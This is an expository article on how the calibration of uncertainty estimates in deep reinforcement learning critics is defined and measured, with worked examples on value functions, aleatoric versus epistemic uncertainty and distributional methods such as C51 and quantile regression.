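# Calibration of uncertainty estimates in deep reinforcement learning and how it is measured

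## Value functions, returns and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to make predictions and choose actions. Most agents include a network that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, and many methods also estimate how uncertain that prediction is. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% confidence ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. Calibration is harder to check in reinforcement learning than in most prediction problems because the network usually predicts an average over many possible futures, while the agent sees only one future at a time.

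### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state, such as a board position or the joint angles of a robot. It then picks an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions and sometimes involves chance. The environment produces a reward, which is a number, and a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a state where the interaction ends.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some point in a run onward, with later rewards counting for less:

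$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and favors reward that arrives soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

A value function gives an expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a policy π. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π.

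One of Murphy's examples is a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving through the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always moves down, V is 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle and 0.81 at the top. In the middle cell, Q for moving up first is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, because the detour adds two steps. If the policy instead chooses up or down by a fair coin flip, the values from bottom to top are 0.67, 0.38 and 0.17. The corridor is the same under both policies, so a value prediction can be right or wrong only relative to a stated policy.

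### Training a critic on its own predictions

The critic is the network that learns a value function. The most direct way to train it is to run the policy to the end of an episode, compute the return and move the critic's prediction toward it. Murphy points out that this is slow, because the agent must wait for the episode to finish, and noisy, because each return sums many random rewards.

Temporal-difference learning needs only a single step. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, where the policy would choose a′. The training target is r + γQ(s′, a′), and the loss is the squared gap between target and prediction:

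$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar w}(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The critic being trained has weights w. The target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic, has weights w̄ and keeps the target from shifting at every update. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r. Q-learning, a widely used variant, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the largest Q over all actions in s′.

A bootstrapped target, r + γQ(s′, a′), is one observed reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate of the remaining return. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) borrow a textbook phrase to describe this, writing that the agent must "learn a guess from a guess". The statistical bootstrap, which resamples data, is a different method.

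In the corridor, predictions spread backward from the exit. Suppose every Q starts at 0 and each update moves the prediction all the way to its target. In the first episode that reaches the bottom exit, only the last move earns a reward, so Q for moving down from the bottom cell becomes 1 and every other entry stays at 0. The next time the agent moves down from the middle cell, the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One episode later, Q for moving down from the top cell becomes 0.81. Any error in the bottom cell's prediction would spread the same way.

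Such errors can be large. Murphy describes a counterexample with seven states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The critic can represent these values exactly, but temporal-difference updates on data from a different policy make its weights grow without bound. Errors can also be biased. Taking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, so a state with many actions that each lose 0.1 on average can look profitable, and the inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier states. An uncertainty estimate that describes only random scatter around the true value will miss this bias.

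Off-policy training updates the critic on transitions from another policy, typically older versions of the agent's own policy, whose transitions are kept in a replay buffer. It can use each transition many times, but the data no longer match the policy whose values the critic should predict. On-policy training uses only transitions from the current policy, so the data match, but the agent has to collect new transitions each time the policy changes.

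### The return distribution and its mean

In the earlier corridor example with the coin-flip policy, half of all runs that start in the middle cell leave through the top and return 0. A quarter go straight down and return 0.9, an eighth come back to the middle once before leaving through the bottom and return 0.73, and so on. The average return is 0.38, although no single run returns that value.

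The full probability distribution of the return is the return distribution, written Z, and Q is its mean. Z obeys a recursion of its own, which Bellemare and colleagues write as

$$Z(s,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

where the D over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution, and the capitals mark the reward, next state and next action as random. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict Z instead of Q alone.

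Bellemare and colleagues state that Z describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. A wide Z therefore does not mean that the agent has more to learn. Someone who had a perfect map of the corridor and knew the policy fully would still predict a spread of returns from the middle cell.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in returns caused by chance, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the value function. It comes from limited data and can shrink as data accumulate. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, which has no aleatoric uncertainty, with poker, which has a lot. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty to random rewards, random or incomplete observations, and policies that choose actions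 at random. Researchers sometimes add it on purpose. Because Atari games are deterministic, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves, so some benchmarks occasionally and randomly repeat the previous action, whatever the agent chose.

Lockwood and Si also warn that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is framed. Giving an agent an extra input may make some of what looked like chance predictable. Epistemic uncertainty does not automatically fall with longer training, since a network can forget early parts of a task while it trains on later ones.

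A very small case makes the two kinds easy to compare. An action pays +1 or −1 with equal probability and ends the episode, and the agent has tried it 25 times. With no next state there is nothing to bootstrap from, so the return is just the payoff. The true Q is 0, and the return has a standard deviation of 1. The agent has no access to the true Q, only to the average of its 25 tries. If 13 paid +1 and 12 paid −1, that average is 0.04. The standard error, which measures how far such an average typically lands from the true mean, is

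$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.2$$

So the aleatoric standard deviation is 1 and the epistemic one is 0.2. The law of total variance combines them. Let h stand for one hypothesis about the environment that fits the data so far, and weight the hypotheses by how plausible they are. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_h[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid h)] + \mathrm{Var}_h(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid h])$$

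The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of returns within a hypothesis, averaged over hypotheses. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the mean return across hypotheses. The two add exactly because the difference between a return and the overall mean is the sum of two differences, one between the return and the mean under h, and one between the mean under h and the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the two terms plus a cross term, which is zero because the first difference averages to zero within any one hypothesis.

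For the coin-flip action the sum is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, so the total standard deviation is √1.04, or about 1.02. This is also the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the next payoff and the agent's estimate. The total is well below 1.2 because the variances are added, not the standard deviations. This sum assumes that the return has a variance of 1 under every hypothesis. If the agent also knew that +1 and −1 were the only possible payoffs, the sum would be about 0.96 + 0.04, because a biased coin has slightly less variance than a fair one.

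The total is a poor measure of how much the agent has left to learn. After 100 tries the standard error has halved to 0.1, but the total has fallen only from 1.02 to 1.005. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) use two limits as a sanity check on their decomposition. With no data all of the uncertainty is epistemic, and with infinite data all of it is aleatoric.

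Variance can also miss epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that under one hypothesis an action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and under another it always gives 0. Both have mean 0, so the epistemic term is zero, even though the agent doesn't know which of these two very different reward distributions is correct. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes more generally that the variance decomposition is exact but summarizes uncertainty only through second moments.

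### Why calibration matters for a critic

If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A single dry day can't prove a 70% forecast wrong, so checking calibration requires many forecasts and a record of whether it rained each time.

An evaluator can check a critic that predicts Z in much the same way as the forecaster, by observing returns and counting how often they fall where the critic predicted. A claim about Q is harder to check. The 0.2 in the coin-flip example describes the distance to a mean that no single episode shows, so the evaluator has to estimate that mean in some other way before counting how often such claims are right.

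Uncertainty estimates matter because agents act on them, most clearly in exploration. Suppose an agent can flip the coin or take a second action that always gives a reward of 0.1. It picks whichever has the higher estimated mean plus two standard errors, a simple form of what Murphy presents as an upper confidence bound. Suppose too that the coin's estimated mean stays near 0. After 25 flips the coin's score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the agent keeps flipping. It switches to the sure 0.1 only after about 400 flips, when the standard error has dropped to 0.05. If the critic understates the standard error by a factor of four, the agent switches after about 25 flips.

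If the coin is fair, an overconfident agent saves some flips by giving up on it early. But a coin with a true mean payoff of 0.3 shows more losses than wins over 25 flips about 6% of the time. When that happens, the overconfident agent permanently drops the coin even though it is the better action, while a calibrated agent would usually keep trying it.

The opposite mistake is to use aleatoric uncertainty in the rule. If the agent adds two standard deviations of the return, the coin's score stays at about 2 and the agent never stops flipping it. Murphy describes this more generally as the noisy TV problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for surprise gets stuck on anything inherently unpredictable. Clements and colleagues likewise regard aleatoric uncertainty as irrelevant or even damaging for exploration.

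Current methods can be overconfident where they lack data. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, fitted an ensemble of ten networks to a synthetic regression task and found that its uncertainty estimates collapsed in the gaps between clusters of training points. An agent that relied on those estimates to explore would have little reason to visit the gaps. The task did not have the added difficulty of bootstrapped targets.

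Aleatoric uncertainty matters more than epistemic uncertainty for avoiding risk. The coin flip and an action that always returns 0 both have Q = 0, but an agent that must avoid losing 1 should choose the certain 0. A critic that estimated the standard deviation of the coin's return at 0.1 would make the two actions look almost equally safe. Epistemic uncertainty still matters, because a few harmless tries are weak evidence that an action is harmless.

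An agent that decides when to hand control to a person should base the decision on epistemic uncertainty. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) argue that an agent should flag states in which it does not know what to do, and that its epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very unlike the training one. Lockwood and Si list a similar use, flagging highly uncertain cases for human review. Aleatoric uncertainty is a poor trigger because a person cannot predict random outcomes any better than the agent can.

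How well calibrated an agent's uncertainty estimates must be depends on the rule for handing cases to a person. If a supervisor has time for twenty cases a day, the agent only has to rank its cases correctly. A rule such as "hand over whenever the chance of a value error above 0.5 exceeds 5%" also requires the probabilities to be accurate. If errors that large occur in 30% of the cases where the critic estimates a 5% chance, the agent will keep control in many cases it should hand over.

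## Deciding what the uncertainty is supposed to predict

An evaluator who wants to know whether a 90% interval is calibrated must first decide what the interval should contain. For the fair coin that pays +1 or −1, one choice is the mean payoff. After 25 flips, the agent's estimate of the mean has a standard error of 0.2, so a 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.33 on either side of the estimate. If many agents each flip the coin 25 times and build such an interval, about 89% of the intervals will contain the true mean of 0, because an interval contains 0 whenever its agent won between 9 and 16 flips. The figure is not exactly 90% because the number of wins is a whole number.

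If the evaluator scores the same intervals against the next payoff, they almost always miss it. An agent that won 13 flips, for example, has an interval from −0.29 to 0.37, which can never contain +1 or −1. Over all repetitions, the intervals contain fewer than one payoff in 2,000. The evaluator would conclude that the agents are severely overconfident, although their intervals are almost exactly right. Widening the intervals to about ±1 to cover the payoffs would make the agents explore the coin as if they had flipped it only three times.

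### Which value, under which policy

Choosing the mean over the single return does not yet fix the target, because the mean depends on the policy and on the discounting. In the three-cell corridor, where only the bottom exit pays, the middle cell has at least six defensible values:

| Policy | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Always down (the optimal policy) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
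| Down, except for a random direction 10% of the time | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| Up or down by a fair coin flip | 0.38 | 0.50 |

A critic whose interval for this cell runs from 0.85 to 0.95 is right about two of the six.

The gap between the undiscounted score and the discounted return grows with the length of the task. An agent that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps has a score of 1,000, but its discounted return with γ = 0.99 is only about 100. Critics usually learn the discounted value, while researchers usually report undiscounted scores, so comparing the two can make a good critic look wrong by a factor of ten. Some algorithms also change the return that the critic estimates. Soft Actor-Critic, for example, rewards the policy for being random, as Lockwood and Si describe. Its critic's values include that bonus, so the evaluator has to add it to the returns.

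Exploration noise affects the return distribution more than the mean. In the corridor, every run from the middle cell returns 0.9 without noise. Making 10% of moves random lowers the mean by only 0.02, but about one run in ten then returns something else. A critic that predicts 0.9 with certainty is therefore exactly right for the noise-free policy but wrong in about a tenth of the runs the agent makes while exploring.

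The policy that generates the test states can differ from the policy whose returns the critic should predict. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) collected states from agents that took a random action 5% of the time, but ran the rollouts without that noise, so all remaining spread in the returns came from the game. This suits agents trained with Q-learning, whose targets assume that the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value from the next step on.

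Uncertainty estimates also differ in whether they concern Q^π, the value under the agent's current policy, or Q\*, the value under the best possible policy. Diaz-Bone and colleagues argue that uncertainty about Q\* is what matters for decisions, because the best action is the one with the highest Q\*. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, compute a probability distribution over Q\* for small problems without discounting. Other methods estimate uncertainty about the value of a given policy. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) tracks the variance of beliefs about that policy's Q-values, and *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns a full distribution over its expected return.

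Q^π is much easier to check than Q\*, because the evaluator can run the policy many times and average the returns. Checking Q\* requires the optimal policy, which the evaluator of a deep agent rarely has. Diaz-Bone and colleagues test their estimates against the value of a fixed policy, taken from a partly trained agent on a pole-balancing task. This is a reasonable test of the method, but good intervals for Q^π give little information about Q\*, which can be far higher. With the coin-flip policy, the middle cell's Q^π for moving down is 0.60 and its Q\* is 0.9. Fixing the policy is harder in on-policy training, because the policy changes at every update.

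### Calibration of the return distribution

Let F(· | s, a) be the critic's cumulative distribution for the return, so that F⁻¹(τ | s, a) is the return below which the critic expects a fraction τ of runs to fall. The critic has quantile calibration if

$$P\left(G \le F^{-1}(\tau \mid s,a)\right) = \tau \quad \text{for every } \tau \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability is over the state-action pairs in the evaluation and the returns G that follow them. If the condition holds, 90% of returns fall between the 5% and 95% quantiles. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) uses the same condition for models that predict the next state.

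When only a few returns are possible, even a perfect critic can fail to satisfy the equation. For the fair coin, the correct 25% quantile is −1, but half of all payoffs are at or below −1. The evaluator can instead require that the share of returns strictly below the predicted quantile is at most τ and the share at or below it is at least τ.

Variance calibration asks for less. If μ(s, a) and σ²(s, a) are the critic's predicted mean and variance, it requires

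$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G-\mu(s,a))^2 \mid \sigma^2(s,a)=v\right] = v.$$

A critic's predicted variance is calibrated if, among all cases where it predicts a variance of v, the average squared gap between the return and the predicted mean equals v. This criterion ignores the shape of the return distribution and does not separate randomness in the returns from bias in the predicted mean. If returns have a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is always 0.5 too high, the average squared gap is 1.25, so a critic that predicts a variance of 1.25 passes even though it overstates the randomness. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the same effect in ordinary regression, where a network that learns a variance includes its own systematic error in that variance.

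Some methods calibrate against the bootstrapped training target instead of the return. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) adds a training objective that aims for 90% coverage of such targets, and *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar loss term. Calibration against the target is a much weaker claim than calibration against the return, because the target contains the critic's own estimate. If a critic wrongly values the bottom cell of the corridor at 0.5, the target for moving down from the middle cell is always 0.45. A prediction of exactly 0.45 would cover every target but miss every return under the always-down policy, which is always 0.9. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* states that its coverage guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning, where the data can shift during training.

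### Averages over states can hide errors

Quantile calibration is averaged over state-action pairs, so a critic can be calibrated without distinguishing between them. Suppose half of the pairs lead to returns spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half to returns spread evenly between 9 and 10. A critic that predicts the same half-and-half mixture for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing actions because it predicts the same distribution of returns for all of them.

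This critic lacks sharpness. Its 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 9.9, while the correct intervals are only 0.9 wide. Malik and colleagues warn that a calibrated model can be useless for this reason, but they still argue that calibration matters more than sharpness for planning. They support this partly with a proof that a calibrated model gives the right value for a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits. The mixture critic's mean of 5 is also correct on average, but it is wrong by 4.5 for every pair. The theorem therefore does not show that calibration is enough for choosing between actions.

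Prasad found something close to this in trained agents. The study measured how strongly each agent's return distributions implied that one action was riskier than another, then rescaled these predicted differences in risk to fit the true distributions. On simplified Atari games, the only rescaling that reduced the number of false differences shrank the strongest ones to 12–22% of their size. It also eliminated the real differences, so the agents passed the check because no predicted differences in risk remained.

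Stronger definitions require calibration on parts of the data. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, set out four levels:

- Average calibration holds over all inputs together.
- Group calibration holds within each of several groups chosen in advance.
- Adversarial group calibration holds within every sufficiently large subset.
- Individual calibration holds at every input.

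In the example above, the mixture critic passes at the first level but fails at the second once the evaluator separates the good pairs from the poor ones.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no test on a finite dataset can confirm individual calibration for a non-random forecaster. If a forecaster passes a test on one data distribution, there is another distribution on which it is badly wrong and passes at least as often. The proof relies on each input appearing only once, which makes it impossible to observe the spread of outcomes at a single input.

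A simulator that can restart from a saved state removes this obstacle. Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts for each of two actions at 49 states per agent, enough to compare the predicted and true distributions one state at a time. The evaluator still learns only about the states sampled. Nobody can replay the same moment thousands of times with a robot or a patient, so evaluators can usually check only group calibration in those settings.

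The choice of groups can come from the critic itself. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group states by predicted value and require that

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S)\right].$$

Among states with the same predicted value, the average of reward plus discounted next prediction must match that value. This condition constrains only the mean, not the spread. It is presented as a minimal requirement, since errors at individual states can cancel within a group. Even a constant prediction can satisfy it. If the average reward is 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, a critic that predicts 50 in every state of a never-ending task passes, because 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.

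### Calibration of the value

For epistemic uncertainty, the natural definition is coverage of the true value. If I(s, a) is the critic's 90% interval, then

$$P\left(Q^\pi(s,a) \in I(s,a)\right) = 0.9.$$

But for one trained critic and one state, the interval and the true value are both fixed, so the interval either contains the true value or does not. The probability has to be taken over a population of states, training runs or tasks, and the result depends on which one we choose.

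Counting over states is the cheapest option. It tells a user how often this particular critic's intervals are right in the places the agent goes, which is worth knowing. It is weak evidence about the method that produced them, because errors at different states are not independent. In the corridor, a critic that puts the bottom cell at 0.5 will put the middle at 0.45 and the top at 0.405, so a single mistake produces three misses. If the hits and misses at any two states have a correlation of ρ, then n states are as informative about coverage as

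$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 states and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. A critic whose method is perfectly calibrated could easily cover 75% of the states, or all of them.

In the frequentist reading, training is repeated with new data and a new random seed while the true value stays fixed, and a calibrated method's 90% intervals contain the true value in 90% of runs. The 89% for the coin is a frequentist coverage rate. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish variation that comes from the dataset from variation that comes from the training procedure, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and they find that existing methods capture only part of the total variation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) measures the two separately by training ensembles both on a full dataset and on resampled copies of it. An evaluator who changes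 only the seed therefore tests a narrower claim than one who also collects new data.

In reinforcement learning, each full training run ends with a different policy, so each critic has its own Q^π to estimate. The evaluator can score every critic against its own policy, or freeze one policy, collect fresh data with it for each run and train only the critic. Either way, the measured coverage is coarse. With 20 runs, a perfectly calibrated 90% interval will contain the true value at a given state in 18 runs on average, but 16 or 20 would not be surprising.

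An ensemble's spread can match the variation between runs without reflecting an error that all the runs share. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) makes a comparison of this kind on synthetic data, refitting a model on 100 resampled training sets to see how much its estimates vary. Such a comparison does not measure shared error. Suppose every run overestimates a true value of 10, with estimates scattered around 12 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Intervals of ±0.82 around each estimate would match the scatter at the 90% level but contain the true value only about 1% of the time. This is a serious concern for critics, because bootstrapping and maximization can cause overestimation.

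In the Bayesian interpretation, the truth varies as well. The agent starts with a prior, a distribution over the tasks it might face, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximate posterior recalibration* that exact posterior intervals have the right coverage by construction when averaged over true values drawn from the prior.

This average can hide large differences in coverage, as one of their models shows. An action's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent observes it once with noise of the same size. The exact 90% posterior interval is half the observed return, plus or minus 1.16. It contains the true value 98% of the time when that value is 0, but only 63% of the time when it is 2. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 90%.

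So an evaluator who tests a Bayesian method on one task may find too much or too little coverage even if the method works perfectly. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes this general point and recommends simulation-based calibration, which draws many true values from the prior, simulates data from each and checks the resulting posteriors. For a deep agent, that would mean drawing whole environments and training in every one. The prior also has to be sensible. *Bayesian Workflow* mentions an air pollution study whose prior generated air denser than a black hole. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) cautions that this procedure checks only the computation, not whether the model is rich enough to describe reality.

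The frequentist version is the more useful test for most deep critics. Their priors are implicit in the network and their posteriors are approximate, so the Bayesian guarantee does not apply. The user also usually cares about one environment. The Bayesian version makes more sense when an agent will face many tasks from a known family.

### Other meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on reinforcement learning also use "calibrated" for properties that involve no probabilities. The best-known case is Cal-QL, a method for training an agent on a fixed dataset before it continues to learn by interaction. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) call a critic calibrated with respect to a reference policy if its estimate of the agent's value is at least the reference policy's true value at every state in the dataset. This condition is meant to fix a problem with methods that deliberately underestimate values.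 Their estimates can fall so low that bad new actions look good by comparison, and the agent then unlearns what it knew. But the condition only bounds a single number from below, so a critic could meet it by greatly overestimating every value. Only the rest of the training objective keeps the estimates down.

*RE-SAC* (2026), a paper on bus fleet control, uses "calibration" to mean the bias of the mean Q-value, that is, whether it is too high or too low.

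Diaz-Bone and colleagues base their report of better calibration on two other measures: the correlation between predicted uncertainty and value error, and the AUROC for telling unfamiliar states from familiar ones (the chance that a random unfamiliar state gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one). Both are useful, but multiplying all the critic's uncertainties by ten would change neither measure, even though it would ruin the coverage of the critic's intervals.

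Even "epistemic calibration" has a competing definition. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, studies classifiers that output a distribution over probabilities, such as ensembles. Among inputs that receive the same distribution, the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the true frequency p must equal the members' variance. For any distribution of predictions φ with mean m, however,

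$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-\varphi)^2\right] = (p-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varphi),$$

so the condition holds exactly when p = m, whatever the variance is. An ensemble with the right mean in each group passes even if its members disagree twice as much as they should. Coverage of the true value would expose that error.

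## Estimating the randomness of returns

A critic that predicts only Q has one output per action, while one that predicts the return distribution Z needs several to describe the distribution, along with a loss that compares distributions. The training targets for Z come from the distributional Bellman equation, the recursion introduced earlier.

One observed transition is enough to build a target. The target is the critic's predicted distribution for the next state and action, with every return multiplied by γ and the observed reward then added. Over many transitions, training averages over the random rewards, next states and next actions. As with Q, an error in one state's predicted distribution passes to the states that lead to it.

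### Three ways to represent Z

Z can have any shape, but a network has a fixed number of outputs, so every method restricts Z to some family of distributions. The simplest family is the normal distribution. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the target y, which up to a constant is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

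The first term favors narrow predictions, and the second penalizes errors more heavily when the prediction is narrower. The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared gap between y and μ. If that gap averages 1, the average loss is 0.50 at σ = 1, 1.31 at σ = 0.5 and 0.82 at σ = 2, so halving σ raises the loss more than doubling σ does.

What σ measures depends on the target y. If y is r + γμ′, where μ′ is the predicted mean at the next state, σ captures only the randomness of a single step, because y leaves out the spread of later rewards. For σ to capture the spread of the full return, y has to replace μ′ with a random draw from the next state's predicted distribution.

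A normal distribution can also be the wrong shape for the returns. Under the coin-flip policy, returns from the middle cell of the corridor have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and they all lie between 0 and 0.9. A Gaussian head with exactly this mean and variance puts over a quarter of its probability outside that range. Its 90% interval runs from −0.28 to 1.03, so it contains all of the returns instead of about 90% of them.

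C51, which Bellemare and colleagues proposed, learns the probabilities of 51 fixed returns, called atoms, spaced evenly between a preset minimum and maximum. For each action, the network outputs one number per atom, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The target's returns usually fall between atoms after they are scaled and shifted, so a projection step splits the probability of each one between its two neighboring atoms, giving more to the nearer atom. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the projected ones.

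The projection keeps the mean but adds spread. Suppose the atoms are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the policy always moves down the corridor. The bottom cell returns 1 with certainty. The target for the middle cell is 0.9, which the projection turns into a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0.75. The mean is still 0.9, but the standard deviation is 0.12 instead of 0. At the top cell it grows to 0.16. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) points out that this error accumulates in categorical methods even when every transition and reward is deterministic. Using more atoms reduces the error, but the grid must also cover the full range of returns. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the range often needs readjusting for tasks with different reward sizes.

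*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduces QR-DQN, which instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, the network outputs N returns θ₁ to θ_N, each with probability 1/N, where θᵢ estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N). The returns can take any value, so the method needs no preset range or projection onto a grid.

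The number of quantiles limits how rare an event the critic can represent. Suppose an action's return is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. With N = 10, the highest quantile level is 0.95, so all ten correct quantiles are 0 and the critic's mean is 0 instead of 1. With N = 200, the number Dabney and colleagues used on Atari games, the top two quantiles are 100 and the mean is 1.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network (IQN) that takes the quantile level τ as an input, instead of using fixed levels, and outputs the return's quantile at that level. The agent estimates an action's value by averaging the quantiles at several randomly drawn levels.

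### One quantile-regression update

Quantile regression finds a quantile by weighting errors unequally. For a target y and an estimate θ, let u = y − θ. The loss at level τ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}),$$

where the indicator is 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.75, a target above the estimate costs 0.75 per unit of distance and a target below it costs 0.25, so the estimate settles where three quarters of the targets lie below it.

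Consider a critic with two quantiles, at levels 0.25 and 0.75, whose current estimates for some state and action are θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 0.6. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 0 and reaches a state where the critic's two estimates for the next action are 0.5 and 1. An update with γ = 0.9 then goes as follows:

1. Each next-state estimate gives one target, 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
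2. Every estimate is compared with every target. For θ₁ the losses are 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which average 0.119. For θ₂ they are 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 and 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, which average 0.131.
3. The gradient depends only on the share of targets below each estimate, so a step of size α changes θᵢ by α(τᵢ − share below). No target is below 0.2 and half are below 0.6. With α = 0.1, θ₁ rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0) to 0.225 and θ₂ rises by 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.5) to 0.625.

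If the episode had ended with no reward, both targets would have been 0, and θ₁ would have fallen by 0.075 and θ₂ by 0.025. So θ₁ falls three times as far when all targets are below it as it rises when all are above it, and these moves balance when a quarter of the targets are below it. The size of an error doesn't affect the size of the move, so a target of 90 would have moved θ₂ no further than the target of 0.9 did. In a deep agent, the gradient changes the network's weights instead of a table entry, so each update also shifts the estimates for other states.

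### Why the learned spread can differ from the true one

Even without a neural network, quantile learning can settle on the wrong distribution. After each update the critic keeps only N quantiles of the target distribution, and the lost detail affects the next target. Rowland and colleagues show this in a task with two states and γ = 0.9, where one state always gives a reward of 2 and the other −1. The largest conceivable return, 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, would require staying in the first state forever, which has probability 0. With two quantiles, the critic still puts half of its probability on 20. The upper quantile estimate in the first state stays at 20 because its target is computed from itself (2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20), and the other estimates then learn from this inflated value. With 100 quantiles, one estimate is still 20, but the distribution is very close to the true one.

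Most deep agents use the quantile Huber loss, which also gives biased quantiles. It is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ and linear beyond it. Dabney and colleagues also tried this loss because they suspected that the abrupt change in the gradient of the quantile regression loss at zero error would hurt neural networks. Clements and colleagues avoided it because of the bias.

The bias can be large, as with the fair coin that pays +1 or −1. With κ = 1, the payoff of 1 pulls an estimate q of the 75% quantile up by 0.75(1 − q), and the payoff of −1 pulls it down by a constant 0.25. These balance at q = 0.67, although the correct quantile is 1. The estimated 5% and 95% quantiles are −0.95 and 0.95, so the critic's 90% interval never contains a payoff. If the coin paid ±100, the estimated 75% quantile would be 99.67 and the bias would hardly matter. The threshold κ therefore needs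 to be small compared with the spread of the returns.

Bootstrapping can compound this bias. Suppose the coin flip comes at the end of a chain of states with no other rewards and no discounting. A critic with two quantiles and κ = 1 learns ±0.67 at the last state, ±0.33 one state earlier and ±0.17 before that, although the true returns are ±1 at all of them. With the plain quantile loss, ±1 is a correct and stable solution at every state. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar collapse to a single point when a critic learned expectiles, which replace the quantile loss's absolute errors with squared ones. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that deep quantile critics can lose the tails of the return distribution in this way, and gives IQN as an example.

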